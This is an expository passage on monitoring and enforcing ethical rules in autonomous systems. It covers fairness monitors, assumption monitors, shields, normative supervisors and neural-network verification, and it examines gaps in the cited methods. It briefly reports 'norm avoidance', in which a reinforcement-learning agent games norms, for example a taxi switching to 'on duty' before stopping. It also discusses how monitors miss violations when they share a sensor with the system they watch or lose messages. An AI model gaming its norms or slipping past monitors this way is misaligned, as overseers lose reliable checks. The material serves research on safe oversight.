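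Intentions are similarly hard to check from a robot's movements. The principle of double effect depends on whether a harm was a means to the goal, but two robots with different goals may move identically. A BDI agent stores its goals as data, so designers can add them to the trace. A neural planner may store nothing comparable, and a language model's written reasoning may not be the basis of its choice.

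### Fairness over many decisions

One rejected loan application can't show that a bank treats two groups differently, so a fairness monitor has to estimate probabilities and report how uncertain its estimates are. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that output an interval after each observation, with a stated confidence that the true value lies inside it.

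Take demographic parity, which compares the groups' approval rates. The monitor in effect pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B. A pair scores 1 if only the applicant from A gets a loan, −1 if only the one from B does, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates the difference between the two rates, and the margin of error is:

```
error = √( w² · ln(2/δ) / (2n) )
```

Here n is the number of pairs, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and w is the width of the score range, which is 2. At 95% confidence, the monitor needs 738 pairs to get within 0.1 of the true difference. Getting within 0.01 takes a hundred times as many.

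This 95% applies to each moment separately, so a regulator who watches the interval continuously and intervenes the first time it excludes zero has many chances to be wrong. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that on an endless run such a monitor will almost surely make a mistake at some point. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also provide a "uniformly sound" version, which has a 95% chance of being right at every moment of the run but needs wider intervals. By their formula, an error of 0.1 takes about 3,700 pairs instead of 738, which seems reasonable if somebody will act on the first alarm.

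The team tested the simpler version on simulated lending and college admissions. Its updates took between 13.0 and 53.8 microseconds on average, depending on the property, and the intervals centred on the true values. But the simulations were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions. The most important are that the probabilities stay constant and that each event depends only on the current state, which the monitor can observe.

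A monitor's estimates are much less precise when relevant states are hidden. In another simulation, the monitor saw each applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the other details in the 171-state model. It therefore needed a limit on how long past events can influence later ones, and the available limit was very conservative. After about 700 million steps, the interval for demographic parity still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that reducing the error from 1 to 0.1 would take about 10¹² observations, or more than 31,000 years at one per second. They expect tighter limits and more direct estimates to help considerably.

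Without any assumptions, a monitor can still report the approval rates so far, because that only requires counting, but it can't determine anything about the long run. Cano and colleagues prove this with a sequence of coin tosses that might come up tails for ever, or might switch permanently to heads after some unknown number of tosses. Until the switch, the two cases look the same. As with the fire with no deadline, both outcomes remain possible whatever the monitor has observed.

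### Fairness that changes, and outcomes that arrive late

A bank's decisions can also change the population it serves. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023), the monitor tracks the gap between two groups' average credit scores. In the simulation, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by one point and defaulting lowers it by one, so each repayment or default in a group of N people shifts the group's average by 1/N.

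The monitor uses these known shifts to combine old and new observations. It takes each observed score, subtracts the shifts that had accumulated by then, and averages the results to estimate the group's starting average. It then adds all the shifts so far to estimate the current average. An update took about 3 microseconds.

Two lending policies were compared. One maximised the bank's reward. The other also tried to give people who would repay the same chance of a loan whichever group they belonged to, a standard known as equal opportunity. In the long run, the reward-maximising policy produced the fairer distribution of credit scores. Equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend to more people in the disadvantaged group who then default, which lowers their scores further.

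This shows that a monitor for fair decisions and a monitor for fair credit scores can give conflicting results for the same bank, so somebody has to choose which to use. It doesn't show that banks should give up on equal opportunity. The method also depends on recording every relevant change. If an applicant's score falls because of a missed phone bill, the bank's trace may not include the change, and the monitor's estimate will drift. The simulation also assumes that borrowers repay or default immediately, a simplification that Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge.

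A monitor may be able to detect some errors only long after the decision. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that plots fairness measures as decisions arrive and marks violations in red. They replayed the COMPAS data on reoffending and checked equalized odds, which requires similar rates of true and false positives across groups. The specification counts reoffending within two years of the initial screening, so a person wrongly labelled high-risk can count as a false positive only after two years. By then, the software may have labelled thousands of others in the same way.

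FairMon's language makes such checks much shorter, cutting the COMPAS specification for true positives from 30 lines to 13. But the single line that the paper presents as the complete equalized-odds check is incomplete. It considers only people who did not reoffend, so it would detect unequal false positives but miss unequal true positives.

The tool also analysed the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025. Software consistently made more than 90% of the decisions about content in Italian and English. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that language and the day of the week may affect the quality of moderation. This is worth investigating, but the monitor did not measure how many decisions were mistaken.

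### Testing what a proof assumed

Monitors can also check whether a proof's assumptions about the environment hold. This matters most when engineers have restricted the environment model to keep the search manageable, because the restriction may be wrong.

Ferrando and colleagues generate the environment model and the monitor from the same description. Engineers write their assumptions in structured English, and a compiler turns them into a trace expression, which defines the sequences of events the engineers consider possible. One program uses the trace expression to generate the environment that AJPF searches. Another runs as a monitor and reports any event that the trace expression doesn't allow.

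Their first example is a cruise control agent with four possible perceptions: conditions are safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. One assumption is that the driver accelerates only when conditions are safe. The monitor for it works like this:

| Current state | Next event | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver not accelerating | Driver accelerates | Reports a violation |
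| Unsafe, driver not accelerating | Conditions become safe | Moves to "safe, not accelerating" |
| Safe, driver not accelerating | Driver accelerates | Moves to "safe, accelerating" |
| Safe, driver accelerating | Conditions become unsafe | Reports a violation |

The assumption isn't very realistic. As the last row shows, a driver who is already accelerating when the car in front slows down violates the assumption without changing what they are doing.

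Another version of the agent never overrides the driver. AJPF could prove that this agent would always eventually either believe conditions were safe or brake, but only by assuming that the driver never accelerates in unsafe conditions. In a motorway simulator, unsafe acceleration caused a crash. The monitor logged the violation as the acceleration began, which identified when the proof stopped applying but did not prevent the crash.

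The second example is a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover patrolling four points on Mars. Here the assumptions made the difference between a proof and no proof:

| Case | Search without assumptions | Search with assumptions | Average monitoring time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, about 12 minutes | 2,947 states, about 4½ minutes | 0.5 ms |
| Mars rover | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 seconds | 0.68 ms |

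*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) reports earlier experiments with the cruise control, which used different assumptions and cut the search from 949 states to 355.

One assumption about the rover was that a command to raise the camera mast always succeeds. The researchers made the command fail. The monitor reported the failure only when the rover issued its next command, to turn right, because the trace expression required "mast open" before that command but set no deadline. If the rover had kept waiting for the mast, the monitor would have reported nothing. A time limit, as in the fire example, would have caught the failure.

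The 2021 cruise control model rules out the car reaching the speed limit before the driver has accelerated. This assumption looks wrong, because the agent can accelerate by itself and its goal is to reach the speed limit. The search therefore left out the ordinary case in which a driver switches on the cruise control and leaves the pedals alone. A monitor would report the violated assumption on the first such journey, which is a good argument for running one during testing.

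In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) recommend monitoring a proof's assumptions both in testing and after deployment. If an assumption fails in testing, engineers can correct it and repeat the proof. If one fails after deployment, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the machine should hand control to a person or a failsafe system, or reason about whether it is still safe.

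### Monitors derived from a proof about motion

Trace expressions describe the order of symbolic events, and engineers write the assumptions by hand. *ModelPlex* (2014), by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, instead derives monitors from a verified model of physical motion. The model contains the controller's possible decisions and the equations that govern how the machine then moves. ModelPlex turns this model into arithmetic conditions on successive measurements and proves the conditions correct. If the measurements always satisfy them, the model's safety theorem also applies to the machine's actual motion.

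In the previous section's example, the safe-distance theorem assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². A monitor in the rear car could check this assumption by measuring the front car's speed every tenth of a second. If the assumption holds, the speed falls by at most 0.8 m/s between measurements. A drop from 20.0 to 19.0 m/s means that the front car is braking at 10 m/s², which violates the assumption. The monitor would detect this a tenth of a second after the braking starts, when the rear car may still have time to brake harder than the theorem requires.

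If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s in either direction, a measured drop of 1.0 m/s could be a true drop of 0.8 m/s, which the model allows. A monitor that ignores measured drops of up to 1.0 m/s will miss some real violations, while a stricter one will raise false alarms. ModelPlex can include measurement uncertainty in the model, but the safety proof then needs larger margins.

ModelPlex can also check the controller's commands before the machine carries them out, so it can catch a faulty controller as well as an unexpected environment. However, it requires equations that describe the behaviour being monitored. Engineers have good equations for how a car brakes, but nobody has equations for whether a patient will refuse medicine. Hand-written assumptions about symbolic events may therefore be the best available for an ethical decision module.

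### Recording decisions for later

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. The recorder preserves evidence without evaluating the robot's behaviour. After an accident, investigators can check the trace against specifications that nobody had thought of beforehand.

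Winfield's robot sometimes wavered between two endangered "humans" until it was too late to save either. A monitor that checked each decision separately might have found nothing wrong, but a record of the robot's target every half second would reveal the wavering. Engineers could then write a new specification, for example that the robot changes its target at most once in five seconds, and monitor the robot for violations.

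The recorder is most useful if it stores the options the module considered, their predicted consequences and the rule that decided between them. This record would supply much of the evidence about counterfactuals and intentions that outward behaviour lacks. But a home robot's recorder would also hold detailed records of the people who live there, including some who never agreed to be recorded. Fairness monitors raise a similar privacy problem because they need data on which group each person belongs to.

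### After a user changes the settings

When a homeowner changes the values in a smart home, or the home learns new ones, somebody has to run the proof again. The home could keep using its old values until the proof succeeds for the new ones.

A monitor can enforce the specification that the module never makes a decision using settings that have not passed the check. The monitor needs only a record of which settings have passed and which are in use. It would catch an update that accidentally bypassed the check.

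Whether the check is practical depends on the size of the module. A homeowner might wait a minute for new settings, but not the roughly three days that AJPF needed to check each property of the three-task governor. Systems that adjust their preferences continuously would need either very fast checks or fixed limits on those preferences, with a single proof that every preference within the limits is acceptable.

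### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor's verdict is reliable only if its trace is complete and accurate. If the smart home's network loses the message that a fire has started, the monitor sets no deadline and reports nothing. If it loses the message about the evacuation, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. The false alarm prompts somebody to investigate, but the lost fire message may go unnoticed.

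Wrong observations are worse when the monitor and the decision module get them from the same source. In the cruise control example, both rely on the same sensor-processing software to determine whether conditions are safe. If that software reports "safe" while a lorry is blocking the road, the agent accelerates and the monitor accepts every event. A separate sensor for the monitor would help, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the others. The monitor's own trace doesn't show how often perception fails, so that has to be measured separately.

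The monitor is also a program and may contain bugs. ModelPlex reduces this risk by proving the monitor's conditions correct, although the sensors and the software that runs the monitor still have to work. Trace expressions have a weaker guarantee. In 2018 Ferrando and colleagues left for future work an argument that the generated environment model matches the trace expression. If the two differ, AJPF may have searched a narrower set of situations than the monitor accepts, and the car could then leave the conditions covered by the proof without any warning from the monitor.

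## Enforcing rules on a running system

A monitor can only report that a machine has broken a rule. Ronald Arkin's group designed its ethical governor to stop autonomous weapons before they break one. The governor sits between the software that proposes a strike and the weapon, and blocks the strike if any check fails. It first checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war, then checks whether the rules of engagement require the strike. Finally, it looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to bystanders, and refuses permission if even that harm would be out of proportion to the military gain.

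Holding fire is usually a reasonable default for a weapon, but a veto can't make a care robot take an action it is required to take. ALMI, the home robot, has to call for help within four minutes if its user falls. If its planner never proposes a call, a governor can veto every proposal and the user will still get no help. Vetoes can also be dangerous in a machine that can't safely stop. A car at motorway speed keeps moving even if its governor rejects every steering command.

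An enforcer for duties like ALMI's therefore has to be able to add actions as well as block them.

### From a sensor reading to an obligation

De Sanctis and colleagues built such an enforcer, SLEEC@run.time, for their rehabilitation robot. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary planner and intervenes only when a SLEEC rule applies:

1. A monitor collects sensor data and converts them into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a temperature of 26 °C or more becomes "the room is too warm".
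2. When a condition changes, the enforcer passes the new values to an executable model of the rules.
3. A simulator runs the model for one step and returns the obligations that now apply, such as "suspend the session" and "alert the nurse".
4. An executor translates the obligations into tasks, and the robot's task manager puts these ahead of whatever it had planned.

A companion paper by De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, has a compact example about a firefighting drone:

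```
when cameraStart then soundAlarm
  unless personNearby then goHome
  unless temperature > 35.0
```

When an operator starts the camera, the drone sounds an alarm. If somebody is nearby, it flies home instead, because it would be antisocial to set off a siren next to a firefighter. The last line treats a temperature above 35 °C as evidence of a fire, and then the rule requires nothing. The executable version turns these lines into nested conditions, which give the following results once the camera has started:

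| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | Sound the alarm |

The result in the last row depends on how one reads "unless". This code checks the temperature only if somebody is nearby, so each exception applies to the line above it. Under ALMI's rules, the last exception that holds takes priority whether or not the earlier ones hold, so the drone would have no obligation in the last row.

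The difference hardly matters for the drone, but it matters more in the rehabilitation robot's mealtime rule, which uses the same nesting. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder. If the patient is asleep, it gently wakes them, and alerts a nurse if this does not work within five minutes. If the patient is in REM sleep, it leaves them asleep and informs a nurse. The final exception requires it to alert a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

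With nested conditions, this final exception applies only to patients in REM sleep. A patient at risk in any other stage of sleep gets a gentle wake-up, and the nurse may not be alerted for five minutes. De Sanctis and colleagues wanted this kind of ordering in their exercise rule, so that the robot tries encouragement before it calls a nurse about physical problems. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. It is very unlikely that anyone intended the same ordering for hypoglycaemia.

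### What the 750 tests compared

To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and worked out the expected obligations from the rules and their formal meaning. The enforcer gave the expected answer in all 750. Although a test of this size could miss rarer errors, the result is good evidence that the team translated the rules correctly and that the components pass the right messages. It doesn't show that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from those same rules. If a test case had a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia in light sleep, for example, the expected answer would have been the gentle wake-up, whether or not that was the right choice.

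The tests also simulated perception, so they can't show whether a camera counts exercise repetitions accurately or a smartwatch recognises REM sleep. A program on a small wheeled robot supplied the conditions and stood in for the motors. The team did run the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet implement time limits.

The obligation reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the simulated condition occurred, with a maximum of 104 milliseconds. The rule model took only 1.68 milliseconds of this. The measurement excludes any time a real robot needs to reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing, which could be much longer if it is carrying a tray.

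To find out how the delay grows, the team generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule. The model's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. The delay is unlikely to be a problem soon. The rehabilitation robot has nine rules with 23 clauses in total, and an artificial set about the size of a published one with 39 rules took around 15 milliseconds.

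The team drafted the nine rules and then interviewed four academics, all of whom worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC. The interviews led to changes, including a new rule about patients who complain of being tired. The academics disagreed about the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protects autonomy, while a third considered it simply a legal requirement, and the team sided with the third. The interviews did not include any patients or nurses.

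De Sanctis and colleagues call a state "ethics-respectful" if no rule applies in it, assuming that the rules cover every relevant ethical principle. If the rules are incomplete, such a state may be "ethics-disregarding", their term for unacceptable states with no way back. The enforcer can't distinguish the two cases, because it finds no rule to apply in either. For example, none of the nine rules mentions a patient who falls on the way to lunch, so a robot that rolled past the patient would not trigger any of them.

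The tests checked only which obligation the enforcer issued, but the paper also concludes from the 750 matches that the enforcer always returns the system to an ethics-respectful state. A patient who has stopped exercising may ignore the robot's encouragement, in which case the rule still applies.

Operators can upload a new set of rules while the robot is running, after checking it for conflicts. This partly meets the aims of Autili and colleagues, who want designers to specify how a system acquires and revises its ethical preferences instead of specifying the preferences themselves.

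### Shields for learned policies

SLEEC@run.time responds to present conditions, which is sometimes too late. As Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge. They developed shields for machines that use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This learning produces a policy that selects an action in each state. The policy may be far too complicated to verify, but a shield makes verifying it unnecessary by restricting the actions the policy can carry out.

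Software computes the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game between the machine and the environment, and finds the states from which the machine can stay safe whichever of its available moves the environment makes.

Take a hospital delivery robot that works near a staircase. It can move back or forward, and has nowhere to wait except its dock:

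| State | "Back" may lead to | "Forward" may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Dock | Corridor |
| Corridor | Dock | Landing |
| Landing | Corridor | Top step |
| Top step | Landing or fallen | Fallen |
| Fallen | – | – |

The computation works backwards from the fall:

1. "Fallen" is unsafe by definition.
2. On the top step, both actions may end in a fall, so the top step is unsafe too.
3. On the landing, moving forward leads to the top step, but moving back leads only to the corridor. The landing is therefore safe as long as the robot moves back.
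4. The corridor and the dock lead only to safe states, so the computation stops.

The shield removes one action, moving forward on the landing. In each of the three safe states the robot still has at least one permitted action, and no permitted action leads out of the safe states. If the model is right, the robot never falls, however bad its policy is. The guarantee also holds during training, while the robot is still trying out actions.

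Now suppose that the cleaners have polished the landing, so that a robot moving back may slip onto the top step. The model doesn't include this transition, so the shield lets the robot onto the landing, where "back" is the only permitted action. If the robot then slips onto the top step, it has no safe action left. Had the model included the slip, both actions on the landing could have led to an unsafe state, so the shield would have treated the landing as unsafe too and stopped the robot from moving there from the corridor.

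Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a conservative model, which includes everything the real environment might do. It may also include things that never happen, but these restrict what the robot can do. If the modeller added the slip and the floor was never slippery, the robot would always avoid the landing needlessly.

A shield can also force a machine to take a required action, provided the action has a deadline. For ALMI's fall rule, the state could include the number of minutes since the fall, with "four minutes and no call" marked as unsafe. At minute three, the shield would block every action except calling, because any other action would lead to an unsafe state. If the rule only required a call eventually, there would be no unsafe state to avoid. A monitor can never report a violation of such a rule for the same reason.

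The shield would still let ALMI leave its user on the floor until minute three, because Alshiekh and colleagues designed shields to interfere as little as possible. Designers who want a prompt call have to specify a shorter deadline.

### When some risk is unavoidable

An ordinary shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however small the probability. On a real road this might rule out driving altogether. Probabilistic shields use a model that gives the probability of each outcome, so designers can accept some risk.

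One common type, the δ-shield, blocks an action if its probability of eventual harm is more than a set multiple of the safest available action's. Heck, Macák and colleagues point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that this does not limit the total risk. Suppose a robot has to cross ten roads, and its designers accept a 10% chance of an accident over the whole trip. Crossing carefully has a 1% risk per road and crossing quickly has a 1.5% risk. Ten careful crossings have a total risk of about 9.6%, which is within the limit. A δ-shield that allows up to 1.5 times the minimum risk would let the robot cross quickly at every road, for a total risk of about 14%.

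Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can keep the total risk of harm under the limit without sometimes blocking a policy that already respects it. In a simplified version of their example, a coin toss sends an agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the overall limit on the probability of harm is 50%. A policy that causes harm in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that causes harm in both is not. When the agent is in room 1 and picks the harmful action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room 2. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, but if the shield allows the harmful action in each room, the total risk can reach 100%.

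Heck and colleagues then construct several shields that give up part of the goal:

- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about what the policy would do elsewhere. It keeps the risk under the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions that an ordinary shield permits.
- An optimistic shield assumes the best. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak.
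- A saturated shield settles the matter in advance, for example by allowing the harmful action in room 1 and always blocking it in room 2. It keeps the risk under the limit and can't allow any further policies without exceeding it.

They have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, but they can get gradually closer to one using logs of past decisions, though this may take many logs. Mathematically, it makes no difference which room gets the risk, but if different people live in the two rooms, someone should make that choice deliberately.

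### Consulting a theorem prover at every step

Shields work well for requirements like "never fall down the stairs", but legal and ethical norms often have exceptions and use concepts that need interpretation. In 2021, Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori introduced a "normative supervisor" that uses defeasible deontic logic. Neufeld's 2022 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, explains how the supervisor works and tests it on the arcade game Pac-Man.

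Before each move, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into logical rules. A theorem prover called SPINdle then derives which actions the norms forbid. The supervisor removes these, and the agent picks the highest-valued action from the rest. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor recommends those that violate the norms least. The supervisor doesn't need a model of how the environment behaves, only a way to label the current state with facts such as where the ghosts are.

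In the game, Pac-Man can eat ghosts for extra points after swallowing a power pellet. Neufeld forbids this indirectly:

```
Pac-Man must be benevolent.
Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.
```

The prover derives that Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost. Extending the ban to an orange ghost only requires adding that eating it also counts as eating a person.

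Neufeld compared this supervisor with an agent that learns the norms during training. Whenever the learning agent takes an action that the prover says is forbidden, it receives a penalty, which it tracks separately from its score in the game. In a small maze with one ghost, the results over 1,000 test games were:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
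| Ordinary training, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Training with penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Training with penalties, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts but made it play badly. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects that a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back. An agent trained with penalties can plan a different route from the start, but without the supervisor it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining penalty training with the supervisor gave the best results on every measure except ghosts eaten, where the average was 0.001 per game because Pac-Man once collided with a ghost just as he swallowed the pellet.

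A larger maze had two ghosts, which could trap Pac-Man between them and leave it no permitted move. In this maze, the ordinary agent with a supervisor ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 34 for the agent trained with penalties and 21 for the two methods combined. The supervisor checks only the current move, so it can't keep Pac-Man out of a trap. A shield could do that, but only with a model of how ghosts move.

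Hatschka and colleagues used their weak constraints to build an alternative supervisor for the same game. To prevent one kind of accident, they also added a norm against standing still when a ghost could run into Pac-Man and get eaten.

### Training an agent to comply

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. A policy counts as ethical if no other policy has a smaller expected total of penalties. Multiplying every penalty by 100 multiplies every policy's expected total by 100, so the same policies still have the smallest total.

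Neufeld uses two methods to train a Pac-Man agent to follow norms. One adds the penalties for breaking norms, multiplied by a weight, to the game score. A suitable weight exists whenever an ethical policy does, but if the penalty is 100 times smaller, the weight may have to be 100 times larger. The other method always puts the norms first and uses the score only to break ties. In a small maze, both methods produced the same policy. In a larger one, where the agent had to estimate values from a few features of the maze, the norms-first method trained Pac-Man to stay in its starting position for the whole game, so it broke no norms but ate no food.

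Enforcing norms through training also works poorly when the norms change. When Neufeld added explicit permission to eat blue ghosts in the larger maze, the supervised agent started eating them. The agent trained with penalties kept avoiding them even after training under the new norms, because its features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. It changed its behaviour only after Neufeld gave it separate features for blue and orange ghosts.

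Another problem resembles the one in the fence example. Suppose a care robot should wait outside a bedroom but, if it doesn't wait, should enter quietly. The robot can take only one action at a time, so the duty to wait implies a ban on entering in any manner. In Neufeld's encoding, this strict ban defeats the fallback duty. The robot gets the same penalty for entering quietly as for entering noisily, so the penalty gives it no incentive to learn to enter quietly.

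*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, extends this approach to norms whose exceptions are open to debate. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. A model of the taxi company's views includes an argument for letting taxis stop to pick up passengers, which doesn't apply when they are off duty. A model of the police's views includes arguments against this exception on fast roads or when there is a parking space nearby. After each action, a "judge" component determines which arguments survive and signals to the learning agent whether it has violated the norm.

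Alcaraz keeps the count of violations separate from the reward, because an agent that added them together might break any norm for a large enough reward. For tasks that end, he also recommends giving future violations the same weight as immediate ones. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, two violations 20 steps from now count as 0.24 of an immediate violation, so an agent trained this way would choose them over a single violation now.

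Exceptions also allow what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms instead of following them. For instance, a taxi could learn to switch its sign to "on duty" whenever it was about to stop. In the thesis, Alcaraz tests ways to discourage this in small simulated environments and leaves formal guarantees to future work.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, aim for a guarantee. They express an obligation as a minimum probability, such as "with probability at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal". Their algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of each outcome, and a starting policy that satisfies the obligation. It then goes through the states one by one, switching to an action with a higher reward if the policy would still meet the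 minimum probability. They give a proof that the final policy satisfies the obligation and that no single permitted change would improve it.

The proof has a gap because the obligation concerns the probability from the starting state, while the printed algorithm checks the probability from the state where it is changing the action. Suppose that a robot must reach its charger with a probability of at least 0.5, and that it first enters either a corridor or a dead end, with equal probability. From the corridor, its careful action always reaches the charger, so the overall probability is exactly 0.5. A more rewarding action reaches the charger only half the time. The algorithm accepts the change because this still meets the threshold of 0.5 in the corridor, but the probability from the start drops to 0.25. As with the δ-shield, a series of acceptable local risks can add up to an unacceptable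 total. Recalculating the probability from the start before accepting each change would fix this.

A policy that meets the obligation may still be a poor one. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two models, with four and six states. In one test on the larger model, it got stuck at a policy with a value of 26.03, although the best compliant policy had a value of 78.71. Occasional random changes helped it escape such policies, but the proof does not cover that version. For the obligation about the hazard, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

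### When no permitted action remains

All these methods restrict what a machine does, but they need different information and guarantee different things:

| Method | What people must supply | What the proofs establish | If no permitted action remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Prohibitions, rules of engagement and reliable target identification | Nothing about the weapon's behaviour | The weapon does not fire |
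| SLEEC@run.time | A complete, conflict-free set of rules, and software that turns sensor data into conditions | Nothing about the robot's behaviour, though the team analyses the rules for conflicts and tests the enforcer | The method assumes that people have removed all conflicts beforehand |
| Ordinary shield | A safety specification and a conservative model | The machine never reaches an unsafe state that the model describes | This can't happen if the model is right and the machine starts in a safe state |
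| Probabilistic shield | A model with probabilities, and a limit on risk | For pessimistic and saturated shields, the total risk stays within the limit | The shield falls back on the safest actions |
| Normative supervisor | Norms, and labels for the current state | The verdict on each action follows from the norms | The agent takes an action that violates the least |
| Neufeld's training with penalties | Norms, labels and a place to practise | The best policies don't depend on the size of the penalty | The agent learns to keep violations low |
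| Makarova and Abbas | A full model with probabilities, and a compliant first policy | Compliance and a local optimum, once the gap is repaired | Where the goal is out of reach, the algorithm permits every action |
| Alcaraz's judge | Norms, and the arguments for and against exceptions | Nothing yet | The agent learns to keep violations low |

Makarova and Abbas permit every action once the goal is out of reach because no action can then change the probability of reaching it. But a delivery robot that can no longer reach the ward can still run somebody over, so it would need a separate obligation not to.

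The normative supervisor and Alcaraz's judge do better in such cases because they still distinguish between bad options. But they need a sensible measure of "least bad". The simplest form of Alcaraz's system treats all norms as equally important and minimises the number of violations. For the aircraft that was low on fuel, it would count two violations for landing on the empty road (critical infrastructure and the 500-foot rule) and two for landing in the field with people in it (people and the 500-foot rule), so the options would tie. Alcaraz notes that designers can add weights or a ranking, as ETHAN's designers did.

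## Verifying neural-network planners

Shields and supervisors restrict what a learned policy can do without changing the policy. Researchers can also try to prove properties of the policy itself. In most of this work, the policy is a neural network that takes in numbers, such as distances and speeds, and scores each available action. The machine then carries out the action with the best score.

To verify a neural-network planner, engineers choose a region of inputs, for example every distance below 50 metres combined with every speed up to 20 m/s, and a set of allowed outputs. The verifier then tries to determine whether the network's output stays in the allowed set for every input in the region. Tests can't prove that it does, because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

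### A network small enough to check by hand

Many of these networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns its input unchanged if the input is positive, in which case the unit is active, and returns 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two of them:

```
y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)
x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1
```

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 3. The quickest way to check this is to compute an interval for each unit. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns at most 2 and y is at most 4, which doesn't prove the specification. The bound is loose because the method treats the units as independent. They can't both return 2, since the first does so only if x2 is 1 and the second only if x2 is −1.

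A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −2 and 2, its output never exceeds z/2 + 1, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Adding the lines for both units gives:

```
y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
```

This time x2 cancels out, and the specification is proved. Passing bounds like these from layer to layer is called bound propagation. It takes little computation, so it also works on large networks.

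If the specification says that y never exceeds 2.5, even the linear bound is too weak, and the verifier has to consider cases:

1. If the first unit is inactive, y is just ReLU(x1 − x2), and the linear bound shows that this is at most 2.
2. If the first unit is active, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again.
   - If the second unit is inactive, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
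   - If the second unit is active too, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

So y never exceeds 2, which proves both specifications. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, computes a bound, stops if the bound is good enough, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats on each part. Here it needed three final cases instead of all four combinations of active and inactive units. On a large network, skipping cases can save a great deal of computation.

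Both kinds of bound are sound, because they never verify a false specification. But they are incomplete, since neither can prove the true statement that y is at most 2.5. Branch-and-bound is sound, and it is also complete if it can keep splitting until every unit is fixed as active or inactive. The network is then linear in each case, so standard methods can find its exact maximum. A complete verifier also finds a counterexample whenever the specification is false. For "y never exceeds 1.5", one counterexample is x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which gives y = 2.

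### Why the exact problem is hard

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete, so any algorithm will probably need a long search in some cases.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, we get a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and have to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this condition:

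```
condition = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))
```

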